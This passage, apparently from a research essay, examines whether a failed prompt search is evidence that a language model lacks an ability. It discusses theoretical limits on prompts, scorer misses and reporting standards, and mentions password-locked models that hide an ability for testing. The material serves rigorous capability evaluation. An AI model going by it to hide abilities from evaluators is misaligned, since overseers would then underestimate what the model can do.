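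On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also ruled out other correct forms of the answer. Choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the sampled answers would have raised it to 32.0%.

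Some of those rankings may be due to luck, especially where the model gave only a few different wrong answers. Recognizing a supplied answer is also a weaker ability than producing it. Gekhman and colleagues showed that 1,000 samples under one prompt can miss a fact, but they used only one wording per question, so another prompt might have elicited it.

In the newer models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact brought out every fact they counted as stored, including those the models can't recall when asked directly. This supports the first premise but casts doubt on the second, because a prompt search is very unlikely to produce the right passage for each fact.

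Rewording a question is not a good way to draw out facts a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that followed the source text closely with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The popularity of the source page and the direction of the question mattered more. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74.0% when the question reversed it. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models did hold the link in both directions.

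Most prompt searches look for one prompt that works on every question. Such a prompt may not exist, even if each question has its own prompt that works. A general instruction to reason first recovers many stored facts, but not all. A search for a single instruction could therefore miss facts that the model would give in the right context.

### What theory says about the limits of prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt for a model is NP-hard, even for a task with a single question. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

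The proof takes a logic puzzle known to be hard and constructs a language model for which finding a good prompt would solve the puzzle. It therefore describes the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet software routinely finds very good routes. Given the theorem, evaluators can't expect a practical search method that is guaranteed to find the best prompt for every model, but good prompts for ordinary models may still be easy to find.

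Yu and colleagues also proved that prompts of practical length can't make a model with fixed weights produce every possible set of answers. Part of the reason is that there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts and 50,000²⁰ twenty-token answers. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, these prompts can produce at most one in 50,000¹⁰ of those answers to a given question. Very long prompts are limited for a different reason. The question becomes such a small part of the input that the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

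These limits weaken the first premise less than they may seem to. They apply to a model that must produce whatever answers someone chooses, even random ones. If the model already has an ability, the prompt only has to indicate which task to do. The theorems also assume one fixed prompt for all questions, and some apply only beyond a certain length, which could be far longer than any real prompt or answer.

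The same paper's bound on how many questions a search needs shows how cautious such guarantees are. For prompts of up to 100 tokens and the same vocabulary, the bound requires about 890,000 questions to guarantee with 95% confidence that a prompt's success rate in the search is within ten percentage points of its true rate, whichever prompt the search picks. Testing one finished prompt on new questions gives a similar guarantee with about 185.

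Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a prompt as a message about which task the user wants. Suppose the user wants one of *K* equally likely tasks, and *B* is the amount of information about that choice that gets through to the model. The average error is then at least

$$\alpha\,\delta\left[1-\frac{B+\log 2}{\log K}\right]_+$$

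Here *α* is how often the user's task comes from this group, and *δ* is the smallest average error from treating two of the tasks as the same. The plus sign means a negative value in the bracket counts as zero. With 1,024 tasks and 5 bits of information, the bracket is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. With 9 bits it is zero, so the formula no longer gives a limit.

Their example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity runs from 0 to 1, patients at 0.71 and 0.79 both report an 8. A model that receives only that number can't treat them differently, however capable it is.

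Text can usually carry much more information than a pain score. A 100-token prompt could in principle carry about 1,560 bits, and picking one of 1,024 tasks takes only ten. *B* counts only the information that remains after the model interprets the prompt, and the theorem doesn't give a value of *B* for any real model. But if a model misunderstands which task the user wants, a clearer prompt may well fix that.

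Mguni and colleagues' other main result, which covers models whose safety rules restrict their output, is a more serious problem for the first premise. If such a rule kept a model from putting the probability that a patient needs urgent care above 60%, no prompt could produce the correct figure of 90%. The model might have everything it needs to make the correct estimate and still fail under every prompt, although fine-tuning might remove the cap.

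### Prompts that the search didn't write or recognize

A failed search gives direct evidence only about the kind of prompts its optimizer writes. If each prompt it writes independently has a chance *q* of working, and *N* prompts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 3/*N*. After 50 failures that limit is 6%, and after 1,600 it is 0.2%.

But *q* depends on the optimizer as well as the target. In the cause-and-effect task, GLM-130B failed as the optimizer and InstructGPT succeeded. Another thousand prompts from GLM-130B might have changed little. Optimizers also repeat themselves, so 1,600 prompts may contain far fewer separate ideas. Changing the optimizer, the seed prompt or the form of the prompt will therefore probably reveal more than running the same search for longer.

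The scorer can miss a prompt that works. This is most likely when the success rate is low, but even a low rate can matter if the ability is dangerous. If the right prompt raises the success rate from zero to 5%, a test on three questions will show no successes 86% of the time, and a test on 20 questions 36% of the time. In those cases, the prompt scores no better than one that never works. A scorer can also reject correct answers because of their format, and a judging model may fail to recognize a correct answer that it couldn't have produced itself.

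We can combine the three premises to see how much a failed search should change our minds. Suppose we think before the search that there is a 50% chance the model has the ability. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 95% chance that a suitable prompt exists, a 70% chance that the search then writes one, and an 80% chance that the scorer then picks it out. The search would then find the ability 53% of the time when the model has it. Assuming that the search never succeeds when the ability is absent, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 32%. If all three chances were 95%, a failure would lower that probability to 12%.

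Nobody knows these chances in advance, but evaluators can estimate how well a search works by running it on a model that is known to have the ability but does badly under the seed prompt. If the search fails there too, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the ability. Evaluators already use password-locked models to test fine-tuning in this way. To test a prompt search, they would need to plant an ability that appears under a prompt an optimizer could plausibly write.

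### Do differences between models matter more?

One objection is that prompts affect performance too little to hide much ability. *Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on every dataset tested, the gap between models was much larger than the gain from any prompt optimizer. If that is generally true, a model that still fails after a search probably lacks the ability. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures in percent, with the best of five optimizers for each task.

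| Task | Llama 3 8B, not optimized | Llama 3 8B, best optimizer | GPT-4o, not optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 60 | 63 | 73 |
| Resolving ambiguous sentences | 63 | 65 | 58 |
| Judging claims about sports | 68 | 75 | 78 |
| Working out who is lying | 66 | 74 | 96 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28 | 29 | 22 |
| Classifying legal definitions | 55 | 70 | 83 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 47 | 52 | 51 |

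GPT-4o's lead over Llama was larger than the gain from optimization on four of the seven tasks. On MedQA the gain was slightly larger than the lead, and on the other two tasks Llama was ahead before optimization. Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

On an eighth task, a set of math problems, Llama scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 81%. Chen and colleagues give no results for Llama with optimized prompts on this task because they attribute its errors to poor calculation rather than the prompt. They may well be right, but a prompt search would have been one way to check.

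There is also some indirect evidence that prompts matter less than the questions themselves. A model trained to predict whether a prompt would succeed on a given question used four measures. The measure with the most weight, at 33%, was how much the target model's answers varied without a prompt, which is a rough guide to how hard the target model finds the question.

Even a large and consistent gap between models would show only that these searches, which ran for at most three rounds, didn't find a better prompt for the weaker model. One could still exist. Prompts can also matter more than the choice of model when the starting prompt has a serious defect. Swapping two output fields raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K from 24% to 86%, a bigger difference than any gap between models in the table.

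Comparing models is useful as a check on the test itself. If a stronger model succeeds with the same prompt, the instructions are clear enough for at least one model to follow, and the grader accepts correct answers. A faulty test is then a less likely explanation for the weaker model's failure, although that model may still need different wording.

### What an evaluation report should state

Government bodies have begun to treat elicitation as something evaluators should plan and describe. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an automated evaluation. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosure principles for developers,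 government agencies and independent evaluators.

Consistent practices for benchmark evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026. NIST's *New Report* adds that common ways of analyzing benchmark results can fail to measure their uncertainty accurately.

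Five details about a failed prompt search would let a reader judge how likely the search was to find the ability. The examples are invented.

| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | 400 prompts and 60,000 runs of the target | A short search can easily miss a good prompt |
| Optimizer | Two optimizer models, with their meta-prompts and seed prompts | Each optimizer tends to write certain kinds of prompt |
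| Number of runs | 20 runs on each of 150 test questions | Even 300 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of 1% |
| Held-out score | 2%, against 1% for the seed prompt on the same questions | The winning score from the search is usually too high |
| Fine-tuning comparison | 4% after training on 16 expert solutions | A large rise would suggest that the search missed the ability |

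The fine-tuning entry should also include who wrote the training examples and how closely they resembled the test questions. Weak examples can fail to bring out an ability the model has, and the model can learn the answers from examples that are too similar to the test.

How much the fine-tuning result matters also depends on who will have access to the model. If users can only send prompts, a thorough prompt search tests roughly what they could do. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so a failed prompt search alone is poor evidence that it is safe.
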